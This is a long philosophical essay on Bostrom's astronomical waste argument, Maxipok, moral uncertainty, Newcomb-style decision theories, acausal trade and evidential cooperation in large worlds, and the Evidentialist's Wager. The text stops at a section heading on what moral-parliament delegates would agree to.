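# Astronomical waste, moral uncertainty and acausal bargaining: what should an advanced civilisation maximise?

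## What is astronomical waste, and why might it not settle what to aim for?

Astronomical waste is the value lost when resources that could support worthwhile lives go unused because a civilisation reaches them late or never. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on what is lost by delaying technological development. Nearly all starlight goes unused, and the energy wasted in one year could have powered a civilisation like ours for many billions of years. Someone who thinks that more good lives make the world better seems to have an overwhelming reason to use that energy to support them. Whether that reason holds up, and what an advanced civilisation should maximise if it doesn't, are questions for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

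Bostrom's paper starts with the loss from delayed expansion. According to an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss from expansion that fails or goes wrong, as when an asteroid wipes out humanity before it has left the Earth. The two losses differ enormously in size, and Bostrom's main conclusion depends on this difference.

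### From unused stars to a priority on safety

Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. On his more generous estimate, a future civilisation builds a planet-sized computer around each star, and each computer performs 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a convincing environment for it would not take much more computing power. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second.

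That figure assumes that computers can host minds whose lives matter as much as ours. For his conservative estimate, Bostrom drops this assumption and supposes only that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean about 10¹⁴ fewer lives, more than ten thousand times Earth's present population.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom widened the calculation to all the stars that self-copying probes could reach, and arrived at a minimum of 10⁵⁸ lives if no other civilisation is out there. A LessWrong discussion of that passage, *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, includes the worry that other expanding civilisations may get to most of the stars first. One reply was to divide the figure by a thousand. This seems a fair answer as far as the size of the stakes goes, since a thousandth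 of 10⁵⁸ is still 10⁵⁵. Another commenter raised a harder problem, which dividing by a thousand doesn't address. The count treats future minds as if they were people like us, but digital minds might be copyable and close to immortal, or might form swarms in which the individual isn't what matters.

Bostrom concludes from numbers like these that making eventual expansion more likely matters more than making it happen sooner, because a civilisation that never arrives loses far more than one that arrives late. Let *T* be the number of years for which the resources would last, *p* the probability of ever reaching them, and *t* the delay in years. Expected value is then proportional to *p* × (*T* − *t*). Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose *T* is one billion. If *p* is close to 1, raising it by one percentage point makes up for a delay of about 0.01 × *T*, or ten million years. If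 *p* is lower, the same increase makes up for an even longer delay. People's actions now are unlikely to shift the date of expansion by more than some decades, so even a slight effect on *p* outweighs any realistic effect on *t*.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk first. An existential risk is a danger that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. He later turned this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

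*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the stakes are this large but disputes Maxipok. Suppose that a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and so make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. If a free, surviving civilisation is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government. Maxipok would be a safe rule if futures were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal and no action could produce one in between. The paper finds no strong ground for expecting this. Different groups might divide up the cosmos, for example, and only some of them might put their share to good use. If that is right, securing the resources is not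 enough. Somebody also has to decide what to use them for, and moral views differ a great deal on that.

### Who accepts the argument

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, accepts every assumption that Bostrom's calculation needs. These are that an extra happy life is a gain even though nobody would have missed it, that such gains add up without limit, that a life in ten million years counts for as much as one today, and that a 1% chance of a benefit is worth 1% of the benefit. Non-utilitarians who also believe in rights, or who value knowledge and beauty above pleasure, can accept these assumptions too, and they reach much the same conclusion if they think that twice as much of the good thing is twice as good.

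People who hold a person-affecting view reject the first of these claims. They care about how things go for people who already exist, so they don't count it as a loss to anyone that 10²⁹ possible people never come into existence each second. Bostrom granted in 2003 that people with this view have more reason to hurry, since only early progress could extend their own lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this point to artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if superintelligence reduced mortality to that of a healthy twenty-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everybody, doing so raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This compares launching now with never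 launching. When the model allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is often a few years, and it is longer mainly where the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

A total utilitarian would wait much longer than that for a small gain in safety. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom's earlier work did much to found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Bostrom himself treats this person-affecting view as one element that a more plausible and more complex ethics might contain, not as his considered position.

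Others doubt that the gains add up without limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free and wonderfully happy, with war gone and nature restored. The paper reports the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A total utilitarian has to take the gamble if the better future contains more than a thousand times as much wellbeing, which is a fairly easy condition to meet with some 10²² star systems within reach. On the opposing view, the value of a future is *V* = *f*(Σ*v*), where Σ*v* is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and *f* is a function that always rises but flattens out towards a ceiling.

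A ceiling on the value of everything that exists anywhere has two problems. It makes what people ought to do today depend on the happiness of ancient societies and distant aliens, which is hard to believe. And if the universe already holds a vast number of lives, one civilisation can add only a very short step along the curve. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so someone with this view would act much like a total utilitarian, though, as *Beyond Existential Risk* observes, with more concern for losses than for gains. A ceiling reliably avoids the astronomical waste argument only if it applies to something local, such as how well one's own civilisation goes.

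The second difficulty is that a hell ten times the size seems about ten times worse, while a paradise ten times the size may not seem ten times better. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, but not to how bad, can find that a tiny chance of a cosmic hell outweighs all the good that expanding into space could bring, in which case expansion may be something to prevent.

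### Moral uncertainty, and two shapes of value

Hardly anybody can be certain which of these views is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning that a person has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several incompatible moral views.

The most important difference here is how value grows with resources. Values are linear if twice the resources are worth twice as much. They are resource-satiable if a modest share of resources mostly satisfies them, so that more adds little. Imagine that a civilisation can reach 1,000 galaxies. Ana has linear values and wants as many happy lives as possible. Ben wants a peaceful and varied society that lasts. One galaxy gives him 90% of what he hopes for, and ten give him 99%. They can easily share, because if Ana gets 990 galaxies and Ben gets ten, each has 99% of what they could have had. But they disagree about risk. Suppose each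 is offered a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of all 1,000. Ana takes the gamble, because it is worth ten galaxies to her on average. Ben takes the certain galaxy, because it gives him 90% of what he hopes for, while the gamble gives him only 1% in expectation.

A morally uncertain agent gives some credence to both Ana's view and Ben's. It might weigh each view by its credence and add up the results, but this requires a common scale. Suppose it counts the best outcome on each view as one unit. With equal credence in both, the certain galaxy scores about 0.45 and the gamble 0.01, so the agent chooses the certain galaxy, as Ben would. Suppose instead that it sets the scale by treating a stubbed toe as equally bad on both views. Measured in stubbed toes, a thousand galaxies full of happy lives are worth vastly more on Ana's view than the best possible outcome is on Ben's,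 so the agent takes the gamble even if it gives Ana's view very little credence. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists five such methods and reports no consensus on which is correct, or on whether such comparisons are meaningful. The size of the stakes on the linear view therefore does not settle what the agent should do. One alternative is to let the views bargain like delegates in an imagined moral parliament, which makes the concern about waste something the agent can trade.

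Suppose that a person's utility has the form *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on a cause, and that *f* levels off but *g* does not. As people become very rich, they spend almost all additional resources on the cause, even if they cared only weakly about it to begin with. This does not guarantee that a rich civilisation will pursue the good, because the cause need not be a good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of people who build endless temples to their favoured god.

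People who agree that more is better will still disagree about what there should be more of. This seldom shows now, because things like health and knowledge are useful on almost any moral view. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will come to agree about morality, predicts that this agreement will break down once a civilisation has all it needs of these and starts to optimise for what it values for its own sake. For example, a life engineered for the most intense pleasure may be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who values satisfying preferences would see little value in such a life, and might think it worse than an ordinary one.

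### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

An agent that had settled all its moral doubts would still need to know which outcomes depend on its choice. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which physicist William Newcomb devised and philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that the person would take that box alone. Nothing can now change what is in the boxes.

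Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose an act based on what it causes. Taking both boxes does not cause the million to disappear. If the probability that it is there is *q*, the opaque box alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that it would be best news to learn one had done. People who take only the opaque box find the million in it 99% of the time, for an expected payoff of $990,000, while people who take both boxes find it 1% of the time and can expect $11,000. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better news, so an evidential decision theorist takes it and doesn't think the choice has to cause the money to be there.

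Updateless decision theory says that one should follow the policy that looked best before one's present evidence came in, where a policy is a complete plan for how to respond to whatever one might see. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it on LessWrong in 2009. In Newcomb's original problem, updateless and evidential agents both take one box. They differ if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they could see the million. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what the large box contains. An updateless agent still leaves the $1,000, because it reasons that the policy of doing so is what gets the large box filled.

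The contents of the box correlate with the choice in all of these cases, even though no signal passes from the chooser back to the predictor. Acausal influence is the dependence of distant events on one's choice through correlation or prediction rather than through a signal. The term is contentious, since a causal decision theorist would deny that this is a kind of influence that should guide anyone's choice. If it should, the predictor need not even be in the same galaxy. Civilisations too far away for us ever to reach might reason as we do, or work out how we reason.

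### What is there to choose between?

If an agent has linear values and counts only the effects it causes, Bostrom's argument more or less settles that it should safely reach as much of the universe as possible and fill it with whatever it values. Moral uncertainty and acausal influence each introduce other possible aims. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's figures, the person who had posted them added that how much we should care about the long-term future depends little on the number, because of acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate serve each other's values because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. In ECL, an agent cooperates with distant agents because its own cooperation is evidence that they cooperate too. Bostrom deliberately left noncausal decision theories and trade between superintelligences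 out of his 2026 paper, along with other matters he calls "arcane", though he considers them relevant and important.

So an agent might give up the aim of filling its universe and get something in return. Ana and Ben want different enough things for such an exchange to suit them both, but whether an agent should honour a bargain it never made depends on its decision theory. The agent might also look for more to gain in other universes. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Wei Dai, 2018) considers universes with far greater computing resources than ours, where what happens might depend on our decisions, perhaps because somebody there is running our world as a simulation. Or the agent might stop putting its own values first. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose wishes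 dominate at the largest scale, and that a newcomer may have moral and prudential reasons to conform to them.

These aims can conflict, since resources used to search for larger universes or to serve the values of strangers can't also be used to create good lives here. Should an advanced civilisation fill its own universe with what it values, trade that for something else, seek influence over larger worlds, or serve a compromise among many agents, most of whom it will never meet?

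## Can a choice made here influence beings it cannot reach?

An agent that gives up filling its own universe in return for something elsewhere has to rely on acausal influence, since no signal from it will ever get there. A distant agent whose choice depends on ours might be a near-copy of us, reason as we do about some problem, or predict or simulate us.

### Copies, similar reasoners and predictors

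Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) begins with a game adapted from one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each send in the letter C, to cooperate, or D, to defect. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everybody cooperates, but only $5 if everybody defects. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting, so causal decision theory recommends defecting.

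Now suppose that the players are exact copies with deterministic brains in identical surroundings, so all twenty will send the same letter. A player who cooperates can be sure of $38 and a player who defects can be sure of $5, so the case for defecting looks much weaker. Each player's letter is still strong evidence about the others if the copies differ only in ways that have no bearing on the choice, such as one having forgotten a childhood memory or another having read the instructions in a different typeface.

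If the players have less in common, the evidence gets weaker. Suppose two people each choose between keeping an amount *a* and giving the other *b*. Let *p* be the probability that the other person gives if I give, and *q* the probability that they give if I keep. The expected value of giving is *pb* and that of keeping is *a* + *qb*, so an evidential decision theorist gives whenever *b* > *a* / (*p* − *q*). With an exact copy, *p* − *q* is 1, and giving is worthwhile if *b* is larger than *a*. If each person is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, *p* − *q* is 0.6, and *b* has to be more than five thirds of *a*.

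A choice gives this kind of evidence only about people who share the reasons behind it. Someone who cooperates because of Hofstadter's game learns nothing about people who find the idea ridiculous. A player called Dennis also can't settle on the rule "everybody cooperates except Dennis", because he wants the rule in order to keep the extra $5, and every other player has the same reason to make an exception of herself.

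A predictor needs a good enough model of an agent, but it doesn't have to resemble the agent. It can then let its own behaviour depend on what the model does. Two agents with models of each other could both adopt the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. But agent A has to work out what B will do, which depends on what B thinks A will do, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites 2014 work by Barasz and colleagues in which programs that know each other's source code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. Humans cannot read the source code of a distant civilisation, and people usually discuss such arrangements as something for superintelligences.

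### Helping agents who cannot help back

Acausal trade depends on reciprocity, so I would stop serving your values if I predicted that you wouldn't serve mine. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld called multiverse-wide superrationality, doesn't require you to reciprocate. If I serve your values, that is evidence that other agents who think like me are also helping strangers, some of whom share my values. You don't have to be one of the agents who help me, or even be able to help me.

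Imagine six people in a circle, each of whom can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. If they all think alike, a person who gives can expect $5 from the person behind, while a person who keeps can expect only the $2. This holds even though nobody repays the person who helped them. Ordinary cooperation could also work if the game lasted many rounds, because each person's behaviour would eventually come back round to them, but a single player who stopped giving would break the chain. Cooperation through correlation depends only on how similar each player is to the one behind, so it would work as well with six thousand people as with six.

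Such cooperation can work even in a line, where each player can give only to those in front and the player at the back can't receive anything. A player who doesn't know her place in the line probably has somebody behind her, who is probably making the same choice, so she can still expect to end up with more if she gives. If the players know their positions, the player at the back keeps the money because she has nobody behind her. The next player foresees this and keeps it too, and so on up the line. Everybody except the player at the back would have been better off without the information. An updateless agent would still give if it knew its position, but whether it should is as controversial as the counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay up after losing a coin toss.

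Oesterheld applies this to a powerful civilisation that comes across a primitive one. The powerful civilisation's advisers recommend destroying the primitive one and taking its resources, since it could never retaliate or repay a kindness. But the powerful civilisation doesn't know whether stronger ones exist. If they do and they reason as it does, its choice to spare the primitive civilisation is evidence that they will spare civilisations weaker than themselves, including it.

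Oesterheld thinks the only agents we can safely leave out are those who don't cooperate on these grounds at all. If we excluded anyone else, that would be evidence that others are also adopting narrower rules, some of which would exclude us. In most cooperation on Earth, agents benefit from being seen to help, but a civilisation that only pretends to help distant strangers gets evidence that they are only pretending to help it.

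### The argument for ECL, and whether anybody is out there

Oesterheld's argument rests on four premises: the world is large enough to contain a great many agents; some of them decide as we do about whether to cooperate; they and we care about what happens in distant places; and everybody does better if all help one another than if each serves only its own values. If these premises are true, we should act partly on the values of agents we will never meet.

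Suppose a civilisation cares only about reducing suffering and has already eliminated nearly all of it. It can reduce suffering slightly further, which it values at 1 unit, or create a society full of art and discovery, which agents elsewhere who care about such things value at 100 units. In another universe, an agent who cares about art has nearly run out of interesting things to make. She could relieve a great deal of suffering that she has so far ignored, while giving up little that she values. If each does what the other values, both gain far more than they give up.

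More generally, suppose that *n* agents make perfectly correlated decisions. Each can produce a benefit *s* for its own values or a benefit *b* for each of *k* others chosen at random. If all help others, any one agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each of the *n* decisions, so its expected benefit is *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*. Helping is better whenever *kb* > *s*. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, and an agent's own values have no priority over anyone else's. The calculation assumes perfect correlation, identical situations and a common scale for everybody's benefits, and Oesterheld acknowledges that these assumptions are unrealistic.

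Physics gives some support to the first premise. In 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark described a model in which space is infinite as the simplest and most popular one available. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly branches, also implies vast numbers of agents, and between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted it in the informal polls that Oesterheld cites. Physicists developed these theories to explain things that we do observe, so it seems too harsh to dismiss the agents as armchair speculation. Still, nobody can observe these agents or will ever confirm that a particular partner exists, and no measurement of the visible universe, with its limited precision, could prove that space is infinite.

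Oesterheld replies that we don't need to be sure the other agents exist. Even if the chance is only 50%, our choices matter far more if they do exist, so we should choose mainly with that case in mind. This depends on what one values, because somebody who cares about average welfare across the whole world has more influence if the world is small, and should give more weight to the possibility that we are alone. A very large world can also be a problem for the argument. If every possible world exists, as some philosophers hold, then everything happens somewhere whatever we do, and it is hard to see why any action would be better than another.

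The partners can't check on us either. In a LessWrong thread, *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld answers that they don't need to, just as a player facing her own copy doesn't need to see what the copy did if she knows beforehand that it reasons as she does.

Checking whether distant agents cooperate would do harm. Suppose a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these games tells a player in Hofstadter's game that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about theirs, so an evidential decision theorist defects. If the postal worker tells everybody something similar, they all end up with less. ECL therefore depends partly on our ignorance of what distant agents do. This could be awkward for an advanced civilisation that simulates other universes to find out what their inhabitants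 want, because unless it is updateless, it has to avoid finding out whether they cooperate.

### Would they decide as we do?

I think the premise about correlation is the weakest of the four. When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to correlation. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

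Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same structure, are a little more encouraging. In a study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, participants defected 97% of the time when told that the other player had defected and 84% when told that the other player had cooperated, but only 63% when they weren't told. This would make sense if people treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's until they learned what the other player had done. But the usual explanation is that they were being irrational, and Oesterheld himself doubts that people have strong instincts of this kind in everyday life. If so, the choices of people who take ECL seriously correlate little with those of the average person, and even less with those of the average alien.

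Oesterheld answers that there are so many agents that being correlated with a very small fraction of them is enough. Suppose that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us, but that a billion others are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. Our cooperation is then evidence of ten million additional cooperators. Oesterheld denies that this is the familiar trick of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous prize. If a box contains a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls.

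This argument is valid, but it assumes a correlation of one percentage point. If our decision carries no evidence about any agent outside our own species, our total influence on such agents is zero, even if there are a billion of them. The possible correlations with those agents are also not independent of each other, because one mistake about how reasoning works could make all of them zero.

Some correlations might also be negative, so that our cooperation makes other agents less likely to cooperate. But there is a limit to how negative the correlations can be overall. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents, a measure of how far their choices move together, can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1 / (4(*n* − 1)).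 An agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up, on average, to at least −1/4 however large the group is, while the maximum total grows with the group.

A more serious worry is that we might be correlated only with agents so similar to us that they share our values, in which case there is nobody to compromise with. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, makes this precise. If there are many agents, what any one of them does in its own universe hardly affects the total value it gets. An agent therefore has to weigh what it gains when agents with other values compromise against what it loses when agents with its own values do. Suppose that a thousand agents are equally correlated with us, and that each one who compromises loses 1 unit by its own values and produces 3 units by the other side's. If 900 of them have different values from ours, we gain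 2,700 and lose 100. If only 100 do, we gain 300 and lose 900, so we would do better if nobody compromised.

Oesterheld thinks many agents will reason like us but want different things, because a decision theory can be used to pursue almost any goals. He points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both think non-causal considerations matter, have significantly different values. Their example shows that this combination is possible, but two people from the same small intellectual community are very weak evidence of how common it is across a universe.

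### Why care about goods that one will never encounter?

Trade on Earth works because people can move goods from where they are made to where someone wants them. Nobody can ship anything between universes, but I may still benefit a lot when somebody in another universe makes things I like, if I simply want those things to exist. I don't benefit at all if I want to have them. People who leave money to a cause in their wills similarly want something they won't be there to see.

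It is unclear how many people have such wants and how strong those wants are. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give relatively little to charity, and tend to prefer local causes when they do give. If distance on one planet weakens concern in this way, concern for other universes may be very weak. Some moral views also focus on a person's own conduct rather than on how things go overall. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6% described their values as consequentialist, meaning they judge acts by their results, and 44.1% favoured views based on duty or virtue. Oesterheld replies that most people with duty-based views still care about results to some extent, and would be glad if there were less torture, even far away.

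The premise is therefore true of only some agents. If Ana wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are, a distant agent can give her what she wants. If Ben only wants a peaceful society for his own descendants, nobody in another universe can help him achieve that, and ECL gives him no reason to help them.

Even agents who do care must know enough about one another's values to help, and this could be hard. Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one small part of human values could ruin a future that somebody else designed for us. For example, a mind that understood all our values except our dislike of repetition might replay a single wonderful experience for ever. Oesterheld agrees that values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky overstates it, since one imperfect attempt can still be much better than another. Evolution also gives us some clues about what other creatures want,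 which may be enough to rule out the worst mistakes.

Cooperation also has to leave everyone better off. This is possible if an agent's efforts for its own values have diminishing returns, or if different universes are suited to producing different things. Treutlein shows that the cooperators capture all the available gains only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their values. He argues for taking the weights from bargaining theory, because simply putting everyone's values on a standard scale can leave some of them worse off than with no compromise. Doubt about whether the partners exist also reduces the gains. In one of Treutlein's examples, where the value of resources grows with their square root, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability an agent assigns to its partners' existence.

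### The causal decision theorist's objection

Causal decision theorists can accept all four premises and still refuse to cooperate. They agree that cooperating would be good news about distant agents, but they don't think that this is a reason to do it. In their view, our choice has no effect on what the distant agents do, so cooperating only takes resources that we could have used to promote our own values.

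No experiment can settle this. If twenty copies play Hofstadter's game and all cooperate, each gets $38, and the evidential decision theorist takes this as proof that cooperating was right. The causal decision theorist answers that any one of them could have had $43 by defecting, because the other nineteen were going to cooperate anyway. Yudkowsky has pointed out that the two theories give the same account of what follows from the act someone actually performs, and differ only on what would have happened otherwise.

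One argument against following the evidence is that it seems foolish in some cases. Yudkowsky describes a hypothetical study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene makes people prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum, while the gum protects them. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everybody should therefore chew gum, even though chewing it is evidence of having the gene.

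Oesterheld first replies that the correlation here comes from a gene that causes both the chewing and the illness, whereas two agents who reason alike are correlated because the same reasoning leads to the same answer. Several decision theories recommend both chewing gum and cooperating with a copy. The second reply is that even evidential decision theory may recommend chewing gum. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, so a person who decides based on the two studies learns nothing about the gene from that decision, just as wet grass is no evidence of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler was on.

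These replies make the evidential view look less absurd, but they don't show that the causal view is mistaken. Oesterheld also observes that on a planet where agents reproduce in proportion to their winnings in games with near-copies, those who cooperate with their near-copies would take over. But a causal decision theorist can say that this only makes it useful to be a cooperative agent, and can even arrange to become one. If somebody is going to copy me tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, I have a causal reason to commit to cooperating now, because my commitment will determine what all of them do. It won't determine what aliens do, because they are not copies of my future self.

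In the survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% would take one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Someone who gives weight to expert opinion therefore shouldn't be confident in the evidential view, but can't rule it out.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is merely unsure whether evidential decision theory is right should still generally follow it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box contains a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box contains ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Taking both boxes causes one more life to be saved, but taking only the second is evidence that it contains ten doses. In a very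 large universe, it is also evidence that many similar people facing similar choices are finding ten doses. Because an altruist cares about those lives too, these correlated agents raise the stakes on the evidential view, while on the causal view the choice is still about a single dose.

Suppose an agent can either cause a gain of 10 or cooperate. On the evidential view, cooperating is evidence of a gain of 1 from each of *M* correlated agents. Let *c* be the agent's credence in evidential decision theory, with the rest in causal decision theory. If the agent weighs each theory's stakes by its credence, it cooperates when *cM* > 10(1 − *c*). This requires more than ten correlated agents at *c* = 0.5 and more than 990 at *c* = 0.01. (Strictly, an evidential decision theorist would also count the 10 that cooperating gives up, which raises 990 to 1,000.) If cooperating makes each agent only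 one percentage point more likely to do its part, *M* has to be a hundred times larger, which is still small if there are billions of correlated agents.

The argument assumes that an agent should hedge between decision theories instead of following the correct one. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with a case in which one box contains $980,000 and a second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time foresaw that the person would take only the second. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the second box and taking both have the same expected value, $990,000. Under causal decision theory, taking both is better by $980,000. Even someone 90% confident in evidential decision theory seems to have every reason to take both. They also imagine that, before choosing between the boxes of medicine, the person could pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which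 theory is right. It would be reckless not to buy the book when lives are at stake, though an agent certain of either theory would see no point in buying it.

These examples show only that uncertainty about decision theory should make some difference to what one does. The Wager also requires that the size of the stakes matter, and for this MacAskill and colleagues rely on people's intuitions. Most of us would take one box if doing so might mean a million doses and taking both would gain only a stick of gum, but would take both if the stakes were reversed. In an experiment they ran with others, participants were more likely to take one box when more was at stake on the evidential view.

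The argument also assumes that stakes can be compared across the two theories. Ana's and Ben's views raised the same problem, because the result depended on whether the common scale was the best possible outcome or a stubbed toe. If one unit on the evidential view were worth only a thousandth of a unit on the causal view, the number of correlated agents required would rise from 990 to 990,000. The comparison is easier here than between moral views, because both theories can count the same lives, and they assign the same value to any act that has no correlations with anything beyond its effects. But the number of correlated agents would make no difference to an agent that gave each theory influence in proportion to its credence in that theory, regardless of the stakes.

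Some agents may reason exactly as we do but want the opposite of what we want. If our choice is evidence that they too get what they want, that is bad news. If they are as numerous as the agents who share our aims, it cancels out the good news that those agents get what they want. We know that at least one agent, ourselves, combines this reasoning with our values, but we know of none that combines it with the opposite values. This is a weak reason to expect more good news than bad. If the universe is infinite, the comparison is harder because both totals may be infinite.

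If the Wager succeeds, it gives altruists a reason to act as evidential decision theory recommends, but not necessarily to compromise with strangers. Correlated agents who share our values raise the stakes, but they also give us a reason to pursue those values wholeheartedly, since our doing so is evidence that they do too. ECL works only if the correlated agents with different values matter more.

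## Does moral uncertainty favour trading away concern for waste in this universe?

The parties to a trade need different goals, but they can be two moral views that one person finds plausible rather than agents in different universes. Wei Dai argued in 2014 that if such views could trade, the one that gives the most weight to astronomical waste would have given up its influence over a universe like ours in return for influence over a much bigger one. If so, a morally uncertain agent might have reason to stop caring about waste here, however much credence it gives to that view.

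### Tom's deal with Eve

Dai's argument starts from a change in cosmological thinking. People used to think our universe might support an unlimited amount of computation. The best guess now is that life and computation will become impossible after a finite time, and that the universe can perform only about 10¹²⁰ operations before then. This limit could hold even if space is infinite, because space is expanding ever faster. About 92% of the observable universe is already out of reach, even for a ship that leaves today at the speed of light.

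Tom and Eve are two hypothetical people who meet while it is still unknown how many operations the universe can perform. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as about today. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the next few years than about anything later. Both think the universe is equally likely to be small, able to perform only 10¹²⁰ operations, or large, able to perform at least 3^^^3 (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, with more than seven trillion threes). They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large.

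Tom loses $450,000 on average by this deal but is still happy to agree. He uses his money to make a good future more likely, and a good future contains far more value in the large universe, where more is possible. The deal suits him if a dollar is worth more than ten times as much to him in the large universe as in the small one, and the actual ratio is vastly greater. Eve will spend the money on herself, so a dollar is worth the same to her in either universe. Unlike most people who bet, Tom and Eve agree about the odds and differ only in how much they value money in each universe.

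### The same deal inside one person

Few people are entirely like Tom or entirely like Eve. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a model for people in between, the moral parliament, which Bostrom was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral view has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. A small group of delegates can still get its way on the issues it cares about most if it gives way on others. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might donate part of her income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

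Simple majority voting would prevent this, because delegates with 51% of the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore suppose that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this lottery proportional chances voting. Believing in it gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, since every vote against its preferred option lowers that option's chance of winning. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so the agent never does something that hardly any delegate supported.

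Dai observed that delegates could trade votes across universes as well as across issues. If a person's moral parliament had been sitting while cosmologists still took unlimited computation seriously, the delegates who cared about astronomical waste would have traded their votes in the kind of universe we seem to live in for votes in universes with much more to waste. Delegates who care little about waste would therefore now be in charge here.

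Dai still seemed to care about astronomical waste, even when pretending to be certain that the universe is small. Either no such parliament existed, or its delegates failed to make a trade that would have benefited them. Whether anyone should honour a deal that was never made is a separate question, which arises only if the delegates would have agreed to it.

### What the delegates would agree to

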